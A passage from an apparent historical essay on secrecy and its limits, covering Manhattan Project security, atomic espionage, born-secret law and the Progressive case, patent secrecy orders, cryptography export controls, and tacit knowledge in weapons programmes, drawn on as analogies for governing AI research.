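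Groves thought compartments saved time because they made people "stick to their knitting". In *Groves and the Scientists*, Goldberg (1995) is sympathetic to the general's view that the scientists were only one of many components of the project. The budget partly supports this view, since by Ord's figures Oak Ridge and Hanford took 80% of the money and Los Alamos 4%. A worker pouring concrete at Hanford did not need to know about plutonium. But a physicist often can't tell in advance which fact from another laboratory will solve a problem, so a rule that suits a building site may suit research very badly. James Franck, a physicist at the Chicago laboratory, granted in September 1945 that the army had been right to be unrelenting, but said the country had paid a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time.

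Ignorance could also be dangerous. Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos as a young physicist, told the best-known story about this in his 1975 lecture *Los Alamos from Below*. His colleague Emilio Segrè visited Oak Ridge, saw workers moving uranium dissolved in water, and learned that they planned to handle enriched uranium the same way. The army knew roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb required and assumed that smaller amounts were safe. But water slows neutrons, which makes fission more likely, so a much smaller amount in solution could start a chain reaction. The radiation could have killed people nearby.

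Physicists at Los Alamos calculated the safe quantities, and Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain them. If the officers at Oak Ridge objected, Feynman was to reply that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff there understood how it worked. The officers gave way, and the engineers changed their designs. Feynman told this story thirty years later and enjoyed telling stories, so some details may be wrong, but the underlying problem is real. The Oak Ridge staff could not ask for the information they needed because they didn't know the danger existed.

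### The spies

Project security uncovered about a hundred instances of suspected espionage and broke up Soviet networks at laboratories in Berkeley and Chicago. But it caught "not one spy at Los Alamos", as Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?*. At least three people there were passing information to the Soviet Union.

Most of what they passed concerned the plutonium bomb. Plutonium from a reactor contains an isotope that releases neutrons spontaneously, so if two pieces come together too slowly, the chain reaction starts early and the bomb fizzles. Los Alamos solved this with implosion, perhaps the hardest part of the design, in which carefully shaped explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once.

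Klaus Fuchs, a German-born theorist who came with the British team, gave the Soviets detailed documents on the implosion bomb. He also told them about plutonium's stray neutrons. The historian David Holloway says in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway’s Interview* that this information was completely new to Soviet scientists, who had no plutonium to test. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, independently described the implosion bomb in October 1944. David Greenglass, an army machinist who worked on the explosives, supplied details of them and the device that starts the chain reaction. Having more than one source mattered because Lavrentiy Beria, the Soviet secret police chief, suspected that some of his intelligence was a trap.

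Compartmentalisation was poorly suited to stopping Fuchs and Greenglass. Both needed to know about implosion to do their jobs, and a need-to-know rule can't prevent people from passing on information their work requires.

Vetting might have stopped Fuchs, who had been a Communist activist as a student in Germany, but Groves relied on the British to vet their own team. But a strict rule against people with Communist connections would also have excluded Oppenheimer. Groves later said that his security system was designed mainly to prevent leaks and indiscretions, rather than to find disloyal people. The spies at Berkeley and Chicago had dealt with Communist Party members, Soviet officials or agents whom the FBI was watching, but Fuchs and Greenglass avoided meeting Soviet officials by giving their information to Harry Gold, an inconspicuous courier.

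None of the three seems to have acted mainly for money. Hall said in old age that he had wanted to prevent an American monopoly. Wellerstein doubts this explanation and suspects that ego played a part, but notes from Soviet archives record Hall giving a similar reason in 1944. Such a motive was hard for the army to detect, because Hall was not in debt or open to blackmail, and he approached the Soviets himself.

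Estimates vary of how much time espionage saved the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in August 1949 using a design copied from the American one. Ord reports a common estimate of one to two years. The two-year figure comes from the historian Richard Rhodes, who reasons that spies alerted the Soviets to plutonium in March 1943, when they might otherwise have learned of it only in August 1945. Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* implies two to three years, since he thinks the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence. Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn*, doubts that the stolen information saved any time, because the Soviets checked it so laboriously.

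Gordin's doubt seems excessive, since checking a design that works is usually quicker than inventing one. But there are good reasons not to estimate much more than three years. Soviet physicists were excellent, and in 1941 two of them had independently calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium-235. The Soviet project was also short of uranium, which the Americans and British were trying to monopolise and which no spy could supply. Ord takes the episode as a warning that even an AI project with security as good as Los Alamos's should expect its key ideas to leak within about two months to two years.

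### What Flerov noticed

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov worked out from scientific journals that the Americans had a secret. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being hit by a neutron, and they might have expected physicists abroad to respond. Scientific Russia's short profile *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* recounts that in 1942 Flerov, by then a lieutenant in the Soviet forces, got hold of some recent foreign journals and found that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet project.

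How much a silence in the journals reveals depends on what else could have caused it. Suppose Flerov had at first put the chance of a secret American bomb project at 20%, and thought such a project would make fission papers disappear from the journals 90% of the time. If there was a 30% chance that they would have disappeared anyway, because physicists had moved to radar and other war work, the silence should have raised his estimate to 43%. If that chance was only 5%, the silence should have raised his estimate to 82%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a careful censor should make the silence look ordinary. The Office of Censorship did this when it allowed local news about Hanford. Breit's committee could not do it for long, because physicists soon stopped submitting even harmless papers.

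Flerov was right, but his letter was probably not the main reason Stalin approved a small uranium project in September 1942. By then, Soviet spies had already sent Moscow the MAUD report's findings and information about German work. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, credit intelligence reports with awakening the Kremlin's interest.

Some important results were published but overlooked. Ord points out that Soviet physicists published accurate findings on graphite and heavy water, yet the countries that could have benefited seem not to have noticed. The Soviets found McMillan and Abelson's 1940 paper useful only three years later, after spies had told them about plutonium. Readers often struggle to recognise an important paper unless they already know how its results could be used.

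### Publishing some secrets to protect others

Perhaps the most valuable secret was that a bomb could be built. Ord compares an atomic programme to an auction in which every bidder pays, even the losers. A government could spend a fortune and get nothing, so knowing that success was possible made the investment much more attractive. The bombing of Hiroshima revealed that secret. Holloway estimates that the Soviet project had perhaps 1,000 people or fewer in early 1945. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin turned it into a crash programme.

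On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government released Smyth's official history of the project. Groves had commissioned it because hundreds of thousands of people had worked for him, many would soon go home, and reporters would be asking them questions. An official account would show everyone what they could discuss. Wellerstein (2012), in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*, contrasts the book's two prefaces. Smyth wrote that citizens could make wise decisions only if they were informed, while Groves warned that anyone who disclosed more than the book contained faced severe penalties under the Espionage Act.

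Groves let Smyth explain the basic nuclear physics. Groves cut implosion entirely, along with most of the metallurgy and much of the chemistry, because scientists elsewhere lacked the necessary materials and would struggle to do that work themselves. He also wanted more names included, because scientists who felt denied credit might try to claim it in public and reveal secrets in the process.

Critics objected that Groves had kept the details secret but revealed the overall plan. The book described the main ways of separating uranium and making plutonium, so a rival could see which approaches were worth trying. Ord thinks the book helped the Soviets relatively little, because their spies had already told them most of what was in it. Gordin thinks it was a useful guide for the thousands of engineers who joined the Soviet project.

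Both could be right, because the Soviets compartmentalised their stolen secrets too. Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet project's scientific head, couldn't tell most of his colleagues where his information came from, and Holloway says this earned him a great reputation for scientific intuition. But he could give everybody a published American book.

The first version of the book mentioned that an unexpected by-product of fission had nearly stopped the Hanford reactors. Officials removed the sentence from the next edition, but Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

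### Who could object

The Americans had started the project because they feared a German bomb. By the end of 1944, American investigators in Europe had found that Germany was nowhere near having one. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist on the British team, left Los Alamos for this reason, but few others reconsidered their involvement. The planners turned to Japan, which nobody believed was close to building a bomb, and an assumption took hold that the United States would use the weapon once it was ready.

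Wellerstein argues that secrecy made this change easier. Most workers couldn't question the project's purpose because they didn't know it. Even the scientists who did know had little say. In 1941 Roosevelt had reserved policy for a small group of officials, and Bush had told the scientists not to discuss it. Wellerstein estimates that fewer than a dozen people were involved in wartime policy. Secrecy also hid the project's cost, which grew from Bush's estimate of $400 million to about $2 billion.

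In the summer of 1945 some of the Chicago scientists tried unsuccessfully to reopen the question of using the bomb. In July Szilard and 69 others signed a petition asking President Truman not to use it unless Japan had first been told the full terms and given a chance to surrender, but the petition never reached him.

It's hard to say whether a wider debate would have changed the decision. Oppenheimer, Fermi and two other scientists considered a harmless demonstration of the bomb and reluctantly concluded that it wouldn't persuade Japan to surrender. The members of Congress who knew about the project supported it. But Wellerstein is right that the secrecy kept out Congress and the public more effectively than it kept out Stalin, and at least some of that exclusion was unnecessary. The seven congressional leaders Stimson's group briefed in 1944 kept the secret from nearly all their colleagues.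 A small committee of such people could probably have examined the project's aims without exposing the project, but Stimson had brought them in to secure its funding.

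## Secrecy law applied to private research

Groves could enforce secrecy on people who worked for him. After the war, the American government also wanted to control some knowledge that outsiders might discover for themselves. Ordinary classification binds only officials, contractors and others who have accepted access to official secrets. President Carter's 1978 rules barred the government from classifying private research that drew on no classified information unless the government acquired a proprietary interest in the work, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). To go beyond these limits, the government has used a special law for nuclear information, secrecy orders on patent applications, export controls, and conditions attached to research money.

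### Secret from birth

The first draft of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Senator Brien McMahon introduced in December 1945, favoured openness. It separated basic science, which anyone could share, from technical information, which a new Atomic Energy Commission could restrict. Early in 1946 news broke of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada. By April McMahon's committee had abandoned the distinction and renamed the section "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information".

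The Act created a category called Restricted Data, which covers "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the nuclear material they need, and the use of that material to generate energy. Unlike ordinary information, Restricted Data is secret without an official having to classify it, and it stays secret until an official declassifies it. Lawyers therefore call it "born secret" or "born classified". In 1946 this changed little in practice, since the Manhattan Project had produced nearly all such information and the army had already classified it.

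But the definition covers information regardless of who produced it. Read literally, it includes a weapon principle that a physicist works out at home. Officials once even classified a lecture by a Soviet citizen, according to a *Science* article quoted by the House Committee on Government Operations.

Congress kept the Restricted Data category when it rewrote the Atomic Energy Act in 1954. By 1979 anyone who disclosed such data with reason to believe that it would harm the United States or help a foreign nation faced up to ten years in prison. The government could also ask a court to forbid the disclosure in advance. American courts presume that such orders, called prior restraints, are unconstitutional when applied to publication.

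### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, sent the Department of Energy an article on how a hydrogen bomb works and asked it to check the technical details. Howard Morland, the freelance writer who wrote it, had read encyclopedias and published articles, toured weapons plants and interviewed people in the industry, using each answer to improve his next question. The government never argued that he had seen a classified document. His editor, Erwin Knoll, wanted to show that nuclear secrecy was ineffective and kept citizens out of decisions about weapons.

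The department replied that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued. Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March and explained his reasons in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). He believed the injunction was the first of its kind against a publication in American history.

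The government admitted that some of Morland's facts were already public, but argued that he had created a secret by putting them together. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, stated in an affidavit that the public literature did not reveal the concepts in the article. Warren agreed, and credited Morland with recognising which facts mattered. As an example of what a skilled reader can infer, he cited the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Warren did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb requires a large and sophisticated industry. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that would fail, and only five countries then had the weapon.

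His main reason was what he called the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly silenced the magazine, someone could later correct the mistake. If he wrongly allowed it to publish, the result might be a thermonuclear war. This argument has a simple mathematical form. Let *p* be the probability that publication would cause the disaster, *L* the loss if it did, and *C* the loss from suppressing a harmless article. Suppression has the lower expected cost when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when

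*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If the disaster would be 1,000 times worse than the suppression, *p* needs to be only about 0.1%.

A judge who reasons this way could ban almost anything by imagining a large enough disaster. In 1971, when the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, Justice Potter Stewart asked for proof of direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Warren thought the government had met that test too, but the harm he described could occur only after another country had spent years building a bomb. The probability *p* should also exclude any disaster that would have happened without the article, so it depends on how easily other people could repeat Morland's work.

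Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote an account similar to Morland's in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The *Madison Press Connection* printed it on 16 September 1979, and the government dropped its case the next day. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed *The Progressive*'s appeal on 1 October, and Morland's article appeared in November, as Parker (2009) recounts in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. The court orders had delayed publication of the information by about six months.

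The lawsuit may also have caused some of the harm it was meant to prevent. Various guesses about the bomb's design were already in print. By suing over Morland's version, the government indicated that his was close to the truth, much as officials had drawn attention to a reactor problem by deleting a sentence from Smyth's book.

Because the case ended this way, no higher court decided whether the government may suppress a nuclear idea that a private citizen has worked out from public sources. Warren held that the Act was neither vague nor too broad, but he did not directly address whether information can be born secret. The magazine had objected that citizens cannot obey such a law if they cannot find out which facts the government has declassified. In a settlement in September 1980, the court released about 95% of the secret case papers and Warren confirmed that the government would not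 prosecute anyone. The defendants still had to pay about $250,000 in legal expenses.

Parker considers Warren's opinion a continuing precedent for such decisions, but it is a weak one because a trial judge's preliminary ruling does not bind other courts. That matters for proposals to classify AI research on the nuclear model. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) expect courts to treat such classification as a "classic prior restraint".

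### Secrecy orders on patents

A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in return for publishing the invention, and the armed forces worry about the publication. In 1950 a lawyer for the US Navy testified that he could give anyone a barrel of the navy's special hull paint and defy them to copy it within a reasonable time, but that a patent application for the same paint "tells the complete story".

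The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 allows the US government to stop inventors from disclosing their inventions. The Patent Office sends applications that might affect national security to defence agencies for review. If the head of an agency decides that disclosure would be "detrimental to the national security", the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order. While the order lasts, the office will neither publish the application nor grant a patent (Patent Office notice, *Federal Register*, 2025). An inventor who discloses the invention risks a fine and two years in prison. Orders last a year, but agencies can renew them repeatedly.

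The mildest secrecy orders forbid export but let the inventor disclose the invention for legitimate business purposes, while the strictest treat the application as classified, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*. Only a few dozen of the Patent Office's roughly 10,000 employees do this secrecy work, according to a former commissioner's declaration quoted in IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners' Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025).

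Patent Office figures collected in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* show that 6,471 secrecy orders were in force at the end of September 2024.

| Fiscal year | Orders in force at year's end | New orders | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 |
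| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 |

The total had risen slightly to 6,543 by fiscal 2025, according to the video *Your patent sucks*. Over the five years in the table, only 76 of the 674 new orders, about one in nine, were imposed on private inventors. The government already had a stake in most of the other inventions, so the recent surge in orders does not reflect a campaign against private research.

The law offers little protection to a private inventor who receives a secrecy order. The House Committee on Government Operations complained in 1980 that the Patent Office "waits table" for the defence agencies because it cannot overrule them. By then, no court had ever reviewed whether an order was justified. Inventors can claim compensation, but they had filed only 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945, about one for every thousand orders the armed services had requested. Two inventors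 who sued the Air Force in 2014 settled for $63,000.

Secrecy orders also tend to outlast their purpose. The Air Force classified the radar-absorbing tiles used on the F-111 aircraft, and by 1970 the manufacturer had 27,000 pounds of secret scrap that only a special furnace could destroy. The Air Force then declassified the tiles, partly to avoid the cost of destroying the scrap, but the secrecy order on the patent application stayed in force for more than four years afterward.

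### What wartime patent secrecy did

The Second World War provides the best evidence on the effects of secrecy orders, because the Patent Office issued thousands of them and then lifted almost all, except those on atomic energy, on 30 November 1945. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, estimates that the office issued about 11,200 orders between 1940 and 1945, covering roughly one patent application in 25, including applications on radar, synthetic rubber and cryptography.

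Officials had chosen the more important inventions for secrecy, so a simple comparison of secret and open patents would be misleading. Gross used the mass cancellation to address this. An application filed in 1940 might have stayed secret for five years, while one filed in early 1945 stayed secret for only months. He compared each group of secret patents with open patents of the same type and year, then looked at how the difference changed with shorter periods of secrecy. He measured follow-on invention by whether later patents cited the earlier ones.

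After these adjustments, secret patents filed in 1945 by firms without contracts from the government's wartime research office were nearly 15% more likely than those filed in 1940 to be cited later. There was no such difference among patents that officials had examined but left open. The gap came mainly from inventions that would have followed within a few years, and it faded afterwards. Gross describes this as a missing generation of inventions rather than a permanent loss of ideas. He found no detectable effect for the research office's contractors, who could get permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers.

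Companies that had received many secrecy orders in a field were less likely to patent there after the war, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small firms and firms without research contracts. Almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the chemical company Du Pont's 1944 and 1946 product catalogues, compared with about 10% of the terms from patents that nobody had reviewed for secrecy.

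Gross tested whether the orders kept the inventions secret by tracking 1,143 word stems that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents through later patents and Google's collection of scanned books. Before 1945, stems from secret patents were no more common there than stems from open ones. In 1945, use of the stems from secret patents jumped, and it stayed higher for at least a decade. Gross concludes that the policy seems to have worked, though this test can't separate the effect of the orders from that of other wartime secrecy, much of which ended at about the same time. It also doesn't show whether Germany or Japan would have used the inventions. The evidence that secrecy slowed American inventors is therefore stronger than the evidence that it hurt the enemy.

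### Cryptography leaves the government

Two of the wartime applications that Gross traced, both on cryptography, stayed secret until 2000. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, had long worked in near-total obscurity. That became difficult in the 1970s, when university researchers began inventing powerful encryption systems, including one that Cocks had already devised at GCHQ.

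The NSA worried that foreign governments might learn from open research that their own codes were weak and replace them, or might learn how to attack American codes. The second risk was serious because encryption equipment stays in use for decades. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that some machines then in service dated from soon after the Second World War, and that the agency was designing others to last through 2030.

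In 1977 an engineering society received a letter warning that papers at its upcoming symposium might break arms export law. The writer gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA. A Senate committee later found that he had acted on his own. The symposium went ahead, but professors presented some graduate students' papers so that their universities would support them legally.

The following April, George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received a secrecy order on an encryption device. A group of Seattle inventors led by Carl Nicolai received another on a cheap voice scrambler. Both orders caused an uproar in the press, and the government withdrew them within months. Admiral Bobby Inman, the director of the NSA, called Davida's order a bureaucratic error, because the material was already in print. His reviewers had disagreed about Nicolai's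 order, and he had approved it himself on the principle that "we should err on the side of national security".

Inman also pointed out that Davida would have faced no secrecy order if he had published his work in a journal. The law applied to people seeking patents, while most academics wanted to publish their work.

In October 1978 Inman gave *Science* the first press interview by any NSA director, and appealed for a dialogue with researchers. He indicated that he would like powers similar to those in the Atomic Energy Act. The House Committee on Government Operations feared that cryptography might become "born classified" by regulation or agreement, without Congress considering the matter. It found no law giving the NSA control over cryptographic research.

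The government could also influence research through grants. In August 1980 the National Science Foundation told Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of RSA, that it would not fund parts of his proposal. Inman then telephoned him to say that the NSA wanted to fund them. Adleman refused, partly because he feared losing the money if he objected to a later attempt by the agency to classify his results. The foundation eventually funded the work itself, on the condition that he let it review any results that might need classification before he published them.

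### The voluntary review

The American Council on Education, a universities' association, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 to look for a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the agency needed. In 1981 they proposed that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to journals. The agency could suggest changes or delays, and a five-member committee would hear disagreements, but authors could ignore the result.

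Davida was the only member to dissent. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge useful in real systems, and that a voluntary scheme might become a compulsory one.

By 1982, according to Wallerstein, the NSA had handled about 46 papers under the voluntary system. It found security problems in only two, and settled both to everyone's satisfaction. The field produced fewer than 100 papers a year, so this was a substantial share. But the agency most feared a single "blockbuster" paper revealing a major breakthrough, which the system would miss if the author did not submit it. The law review article *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* judged that the system had failed and called for legislation.

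The procedure resembled Breit's in 1940, but Breit could point to the war to persuade his colleagues, and fellow physicists reviewed their work. The cryptographers had to trust an intelligence agency that often could not explain its objections. The House committee summed up the agency's usual message to authors as "We'd rather you didn't publish this, but we can't tell you why."

### Classified or unrestricted

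Cryptography was part of a wider argument about whether open science was helping the Soviet Union. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) recalls that a 1982 Academy review rejected "security through secrecy" on the grounds that it would discourage research and eventually weaken American technology and security.

President Reagan largely accepted this view in September 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. If the government funds such research and thinks the results need protection, it must classify them. It may not restrict how researchers conduct or report the unclassified research it funds unless a statute provides for it.

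This rule protects universities from vague demands to keep unclassified work secret. Officials must decide whether a subject is dangerous enough to justify clearances, guarded rooms and the loss of most foreign students. However, the rule gives them few ways to restrict results that are dangerous but not classified. This became a problem in 2011, when American advisers wanted details removed from two bird flu papers. Export laws still apply under the rule, and they became the main way of controlling encryption.

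### Code as speech

American arms export rules treated encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. In 1994 the State Department allowed Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which contained printed computer code, to be exported without a licence, but refused to let an engineer export a disk with the same code on it.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the rules in 1995. He had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish the code and a paper explaining it. Mark and Scher recount his complaint that he was "not free to teach the Snuffle algorithm". The district court agreed that code is speech and held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. In May 1999 two of three appeals judges upheld the decision for source code, the version of a program that people write and read. The appeals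 court then withdrew that opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case.

In January 2000, before the rehearing, the government relaxed the rules. Companies could export retail encryption products of any strength to most countries after a single technical review. Programmers could put open-source encryption code on the internet if they notified the government. As in the *Progressive* case, the circumstances changed before the courts had given a binding answer.

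By then the government had strong commercial reasons to give way. Banks, software companies and online shops all wanted encryption in the 1990s, whereas hardly any business had wanted the secrets of implosion in the 1940s. American companies sold foreign customers weakened products, often with 40-bit keys, to satisfy the export rules. Such a key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher using spare computers searched enough of them in eight days to decrypt a message protected by the export version of the Netscape browser. Customers who wanted stronger encryption had reason to buy from foreign competitors.

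Martin Hellman, a cryptographer at Stanford, had made a similar argument in 1980. He believed that modern electronics made secure systems easy to build and that other countries had the necessary experts, so keeping public encryption weak would do little to preserve American intelligence gathering. He also thought the United States would suffer most from weak encryption because it was the world's most computerised country. Hellman was right that the expertise was international, but he could not see what the NSA was learning from its intercepts, so he may have underestimated the benefit of delay.

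In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) compares encryption with nuclear technology, genetic engineering and the internet, and observes that effective controls usually target physical things. Using strong encryption, however, required only an ordinary computer and a copy of the code.

In October 2000, after an open international competition, the American government chose a design by two Belgians as the new encryption standard for its own unclassified data.

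## What a rival needs besides information: skill, materials and equipment

A government that knows exactly how a nuclear bomb works still has to build one, whereas anyone with a computer can use a published encryption standard. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists requirements for building a bomb that include enriched uranium or plutonium, chemists, electronics specialists, processing plants, money, and institutions that can manage a huge construction project. Little of this is information, so a rival who steals every secret may still fail. A rival may also work out the secrets without stealing any, and in the 1960s an American weapons laboratory tested how hard that would be.

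### The Nth Country Experiment

By early 1964 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had nuclear weapons, and American officials worried about the "Nth country", the next to get them. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the laboratory at Livermore, California, wanted to know whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could design one from unclassified sources.

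Livermore gave the job to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The National Security Archive (2025), which collects declassified documents, describes the rules. The physicists could use only open literature and unclassified computing and technical help. They communicated with the committee supervising them only in writing, so that no expert could give away an answer through facial expression. They still needed security clearances, because any weapon design they produced would be Restricted Data.

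The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took almost three, mostly part-time. Dobson and Selden submitted their final design for a "hypothetical test" in April 1967, then spent months briefing agencies such as the CIA. They didn't learn whether the design would have worked until after their last briefing at Livermore, when James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", roughly the size of the Hiroshima explosion.

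So by the mid-1960s, secrecy about the basic design gave little protection against a country with a few good physicists. The three men thought they had two advantages over the scientists at Los Alamos. They knew from the start that a bomb was possible, and they could read two decades of published research on explosives, reactors and nuclear physics. They did not think their approach would work for a hydrogen bomb, because they saw no way to design a credible one without a test.

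Nobody built the physicists' bomb, so the experiment could not show whether a small country could have made the parts, or how many attempts it would have needed. The physicists were also unusually able. When an official asked whether any three physicists could have succeeded, Frank said no, because these three were in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. They also had the library and computers of a weapons laboratory. But they chose the harder of the two known types of bomb, partly because it appealed to them more as a problem. Two reviewers pointed out that a real government might have preferred quick results.

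According to the experiment's own cost estimate, most of the expense of a small weapons programme was in producing plutonium. That would still take a reactor and processing plants costing about $60 million, several hundred staff, and another $10 million a year.

### Skill that is hard to write down

Frank told officials that many people after the war had imagined a secret that could reach another country on a few sheets of paper. He thought most technical people knew that understanding was much harder to transfer. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) go further in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, arguing that nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented if weapons designers stopped working and trained no successors. A later government could still build them, but it would have to repeat much of the original invention.

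In the newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi draw partly on interviews with designers at Los Alamos and Livermore. These designers had computer programs of up to a million lines for simulating explosions, but they insisted that the programs did not replace human judgement. Mackenzie and Spinardi write that the United States had no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers.

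The article also describes how badly physicists underestimated the engineering. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand people. Even with Fuchs's description, Soviet designers took four years to copy the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also began by trying to copy the American design, with several scientists who had worked on the original, and took longer than the Manhattan Project.

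These comparisons exaggerate the importance of design skill, because both countries also had to produce plutonium, the Soviet Union after a devastating war. Mackenzie and Spinardi mention this themselves, and they accept that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly, as South Africa to some extent did. A shortage of skill probably does more to prevent sophisticated weapons than crude ones.

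Biological weapons are a better test of the argument, because the materials are easier to get. Pathogens exist in nature, and drug companies use much of the same equipment that a weapons programme would. If materials were the only obstacle, more states and terrorist groups should have succeeded in making them. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) concludes from past programmes, including the American and Soviet ones, that even gathering the necessary information and expertise does not guarantee success.

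Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and a colleague interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists. In the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she describes Vector, a Soviet facility founded in the 1970s under a famous smallpox expert. Its staff were excellent virologists, but they needed about five years of practice before they could do weapons work, even with experienced weapons scientists from another facility training them. American veterans, whose programme had started without such teachers, told her they had needed about two decades. Skill with one organism was of little use with another, so a group that failed and switched organisms largely had to start again.

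Experts often forget how much they know. When Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked a former Soviet scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon, he said it would be easy. She then asked him to go through the process stage by stage. At each stage he thought of something else the terrorists would have to know, and by the end he had decided it wasn't so simple.

Her 2014 book also covers smaller programmes. Iraq worked on biological weapons for about twenty years and spent over $80 million in the last five, but its bombs would have destroyed most of the agents inside them. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, spent six years and about $10 million on anthrax and botulinum weapons and failed at every stage. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of the book, adds that the cult lost some of its skill when it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for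 security reasons. Hiding a programme makes it harder to hire people, ask for advice and stay in one place, all of which help people learn. In the Soviet programme, secrecy and rigid planning encouraged staff to follow correct procedures rather than solve problems, and sometimes to fake results.

However, the Soviet Union produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria. In 1995 Aum released sarin, a nerve agent its own chemists had made, on the Tokyo subway and killed at least a dozen people. A group may have the skill to make one weapon but not another. The evidence also comes from a handful of programmes, all of which began before laboratories could cheaply order or edit genes.

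### The Fogbank problem

Even the organisation that developed a technique can lose the ability to use it. In 2000 the American nuclear weapons agency decided to resume making a material codenamed Fogbank, which it needed to refurbish the W76, a submarine-launched warhead. Workers at Oak Ridge had made it in the 1980s. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the agency had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. Most of the old production facilities had been dismantled.

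The agency built a new plant, but in March 2007 it found problems with the final batches. An emergency effort failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was a year late. The extra spending came to $69 million, including $24 million to keep an assembly plant on standby.

The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* gives the explanation Los Alamos later published. The new process made Fogbank purer, but the warhead needed the old impurity. The original workers had apparently included it without realising it mattered, so they could not have recorded its importance or told their successors.

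GAO blamed management for much of the difficulty in remaking Fogbank, which people often cite as an example of lost knowledge. The National Nuclear Security Administration opened the new plant about a year late and made too little use of a small pilot plant that had survived. It also put off developing a substitute because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again, even though a review of an earlier warhead programme had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

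The setback was also modest. The $69 million was about 2% of what the agency then expected the whole W76 programme to cost, and the agency did recover the skill. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes the agency's assurance that the new material is at least as good as the original. A country without America's laboratories, money and old samples would presumably have struggled for longer.

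### Can machines or AI replace skill?

A government can hire people who already have the skill, as Vector did when it brought in its trainers. It can also buy machines that do the delicate work. Eden and colleagues ask whether Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument will still hold with CRISPR, a gene-editing method that is much faster and more precise than earlier ones. She argues in her book that new instruments rarely automate a whole task, and that users still need skill to notice when something has gone wrong. Automated laboratories partly support her argument. In *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, Sisson (2026) describes robots that work around the clock on problems from battery chemistry to cancer therapies, with human help when they break down.

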